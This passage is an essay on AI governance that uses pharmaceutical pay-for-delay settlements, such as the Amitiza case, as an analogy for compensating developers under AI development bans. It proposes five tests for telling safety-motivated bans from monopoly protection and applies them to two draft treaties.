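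Companies can settle without payments for delay. Brennan (2016), in *FTC: Pay-For-Delay Deals Decrease Significantly After Supreme Court Ruling*, reports that there were about half as many potential pay-for-delay deals in 2014 as in 2012, the last full year before the Supreme Court's ruling. Over the same period, total settlements rose from 145 to 160. This is some evidence against Roberts's fear that the ruling would discourage settlement.

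### Payments that don't look like payments

A payment may also be hard to recognise. The FTC study found that in about a quarter of settlements with the first generic maker to challenge a patent, the brand-name company promised not to sell its own generic version. The law already gave the first challenger 180 days without competition from other generic makers, so the promise left it with no generic competitors during that period.

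The disputed payment in a case over Amitiza, a constipation medicine, was part of a royalty. National Law Review's *Lessons From Landmark Jury Verdict in Amitiza Reverse Payment Antitrust Case* explains that Takeda, which sold the drug, settled with the generic maker Par in 2014. Par agreed not to sell its generic until January 2021 and then to pay Takeda half its gross profit. The royalty would fall to 15% if one more generic appeared and to zero if two did. Takeda kept the right to sell its own generic, but would have lost much of the royalty by doing so. The buyers argued that this amounted to a promise not to compete with Par's generic.

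In May 2026 a jury agreed and found that without the deal a generic would have arrived in April 2018, 33 months earlier. The verdict was the first trial victory for private plaintiffs in a pay-for-delay case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Takeda Hit With $885 Million Verdict in Pay-for-Delay Case* (2026). Raymond reports for Reuters that American law allows the damages to be tripled. Law360's *Takeda Can't Decertify Amitiza Class After $885M Jury Loss* reports that the court has since refused to break up one group of buyers suing together.

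The royalty gave both companies a reason to hope that no other generic would arrive. Shares in a dominant AI company would likewise give an independent developer a stake in high prices and in keeping out the next independent. A payment that rose with the value of AI but didn't depend on the dominant company's profits would avoid this.

### Who the consumers are in AI

Patients and insurers weren't parties to the deals that kept their medicines expensive. Their closest counterparts in AI are the people and businesses that would have bought the independent's models. Some would have paid less, and others would have found something the dominant power doesn't sell, such as a model that works well in a minor language or runs without sending data abroad. People who would have started competing laboratories later also lose, and they don't yet have a project that anyone could put a value on.

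Under Nozick's principle, compensation goes to the people a ban forbids to act, so these customers have no claim for losing a supplier. They may even fund the independent's compensation through the prices they pay.

Keeping a generic drug off the market makes nobody safer, because the generic has the same active ingredient as the original and needs official approval. Closing a dangerous laboratory could save lives, including those of its customers. Pay-for-delay is therefore a good model only for bans that have no safety reason. The difficult cases are those in which the danger is real and the dominant power also profits from exaggerating it.

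### Terms for customers who might compete

Leading AI companies already restrict what customers may build with their models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models without Anthropic's express approval. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. A reseller's 2024 copy of OpenAI's terms makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data.

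Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives both safety and commercial reasons for restricting this use. It warns that a model trained on Claude's output won't have Claude's safety measures and that Anthropic can't see how anyone uses it. It also objects to customers using the company's investment to build direct competitors. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is ordinary for a business.

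But the commercial reason fits the wording better. A customer needs permission to train a rival to Claude, even if the customer is careful and the model is safe. The clause on competition doesn't restrict a careless customer whose dangerous model competes with nothing Anthropic sells, though other rules may. A restriction designed only for safety would depend on what the new model could do and how its developer controlled it. OpenAI's exception doesn't show the motive, since a model that sorts documents is both less dangerous and less of a competitor than a chatbot.

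These terms do limited harm while customers can go to another company or build models without anyone's help, but they would have much more effect under a ban. An independent who had closed his laboratory in return for access couldn't use that access to build models that competed with the provider's, even smaller ones that the ban allowed. He would have given up one kind of development under the ban and another under the contract, and received compensation only for the first. Anthropic's terms also let it change its prices on 30 days' notice, and a dominant power with that right could take back its compensation by raising prices.

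### Companies that ask for regulation

Large developers have been asking governments for rules since at least 2023. That year the economist James Broughel noted in *Rules for Robots* that Sam Altman of OpenAI had advocated oversight of the most powerful AI tools and that Microsoft had published its own plan for regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules". Large developers also supported two California bills that year, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent checks of AI.

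Economists have long distrusted such requests. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over new competitors is among the things they want most. He used as evidence the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where these competed less with the railways, which suggests that the railways had influenced the limits. But states with better roads also allowed heavier lorries, as one would expect if they cared about damage to the roads, so the same rule could serve both the public and a competitor.

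Other economists think unregulated companies would move too fast. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology whose dangers society discovers only gradually. Companies that don't bear all the harm they cause adopt it sooner than would be best for everyone. On this view, a developer might sincerely ask for rules because slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage.

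Broughel accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and markets fail badly, but he finds that many proposals for AI agencies and licences lack detail and evidence. He also thinks that companies often have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their money or reputation. But OpenAI had those reasons and still missed the warning signs in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called for national rules two months after the attack. It may have learned how badly its own controls could fail, or it may have expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it.

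What a law does is better evidence of whether it protects a monopoly than who supports it. Illinois SB 315 has a revenue threshold of $500 million, so its main burden falls on the largest developers. This counts against the view that large companies support regulation only to crush small ones. Suppose an audit costs $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold. The threshold spares a company with $50 million in revenue, which would otherwise have to spend 10% of it on the audit and might never recover the cost.

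A law with such a threshold may leave a gap in safety, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with rich investors could train a very powerful model before selling anything. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that laboratory, but small companies would again bear the cost of audits unless someone else paid for them.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers even fewer developers. NDTV Profit, in "'Robust Internal Control'" (September 2026), lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promise in court. The accord doesn't create a monopoly, because it doesn't forbid anyone to develop AI. It could become the basis for one if a company had to join before it could buy chips. Nvidia, which signed, is the leading seller of AI chips.

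### Five tests

Outsiders can see which terms a dominant power accepts, even though they can't observe its motives. A power that cares only about safety gives up little by agreeing to some terms that a power seeking a monopoly would resist.

A deal looks more like compensation than the purchase of a monopoly if its terms require the dominant power to stop doing whatever it forbids. If training a certain kind of model is too dangerous for an independent developer, the dominant power should either stop training such models or prove that its own methods are much safer. This test can mislead when the dominant power agrees to stop only after it is far ahead, because a general halt then preserves its lead.

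An outsider who meets the safety standard should also be able to build AI. The dominant power would have to publish the standard in advance, and meeting it shouldn't cost so much that only the dominant power can afford to. If nobody can meet the standard yet, including the dominant power, excluding outsiders isn't a sign of a monopoly.

The test of prices and profits comes from the example at the start of this section. If the dominant power can earn no more after the ban than before it, it has no financial reason to close a harmless laboratory. In practice, someone would have to estimate what the power would have earned under competition, and the power could disguise profit as salaries or research costs. Even an imperfect limit would reduce the temptation to close harmless laboratories. A dominant power that refused any limit would have to explain how high prices improve safety. It might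 answer that they pay for better security, and outsiders could check this in its accounts.

Whoever judges the danger must be independent of both parties and able to continue the inquiry when both want to stop. Since 2003, American drug companies have had to send certain settlements to the authorities within ten days of signing. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator examine a ban before customers had paid for it. Customers should be able to complain as well. Buyers of the drug Amitiza had that right, but they didn't sue until seven years after the settlement and waited another five for a verdict.

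Finally, the ban should end when the danger does. Nobody can set an expiry date for the danger from AI in advance, as the law does for a patent, so the dominant power could instead have to prove the danger again every few years, with the ban lapsing if it failed to do so. A political deadlock might then end a ban that people still needed. To prevent this, an outside judge could extend the ban briefly while the parties argued, provided that the dominant power earned nothing extra from the extension.

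### Two proposals

Under Forethought's draft treaty, an American-led project builds AGI and pays other countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues propose a US–Chinese freeze. The questions that distinguish compensation from the purchase of a monopoly have very different answers for these two proposals.

| Test | Forethought's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ban bind the dominant power's own risky work? | No, the project may train above the limit | Yes for new models, but existing ones stay in use |
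| Can an outsider qualify by being safe? | Only if the project approves | No, and neither can anyone else |
| Are prices and profits limited? | Sharing profits with outsiders doesn't limit them | Halting training doesn't limit them |
| Who judges? | Members, with 52% of the votes American | A council led by the United States and China |
| Does the ban end when the risk does? | The project would have to approve its own competitors | The United States and China would have to agree |

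By these tests, Forethought's draft looks much more like the purchase of a monopoly, although it comes closest to Nozick in what it offers outsiders. The project would keep building what others may not, decide who else could build it, and pay outsiders a share of the profits. Those outsiders would benefit from high prices, as Takeda and Par benefited from the absence of other generics. The ban could still be justified, since a single well-guarded project might be safer than ten in a race, but the project would have a financial reason to say so whether or not it was true.

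Some changes would help without making the project less safe. An outside body could approve other developers' training runs under the same rules the project has to follow. Countries could be paid based on what they lost instead of on the project's profits. The project could also sell access to everyone at a capped price.

The draft by Scher and colleagues does better because the two leading powers would give up new frontier models themselves. But the freeze would also protect the owners of existing models from better competitors, and the leading companies are based in the two countries whose governments would decide when to end it. Capping the price of access to existing models would reduce this advantage.

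The two drafts would also raise the money for compensation differently. Forethought's project could pay outsiders from the profits that the ban protects, so paying them would do little to make it reconsider the ban. Governments that had stopped their own development would probably have to ask taxpayers for the money, and taxpayers would want to know whether the danger justified the expense.
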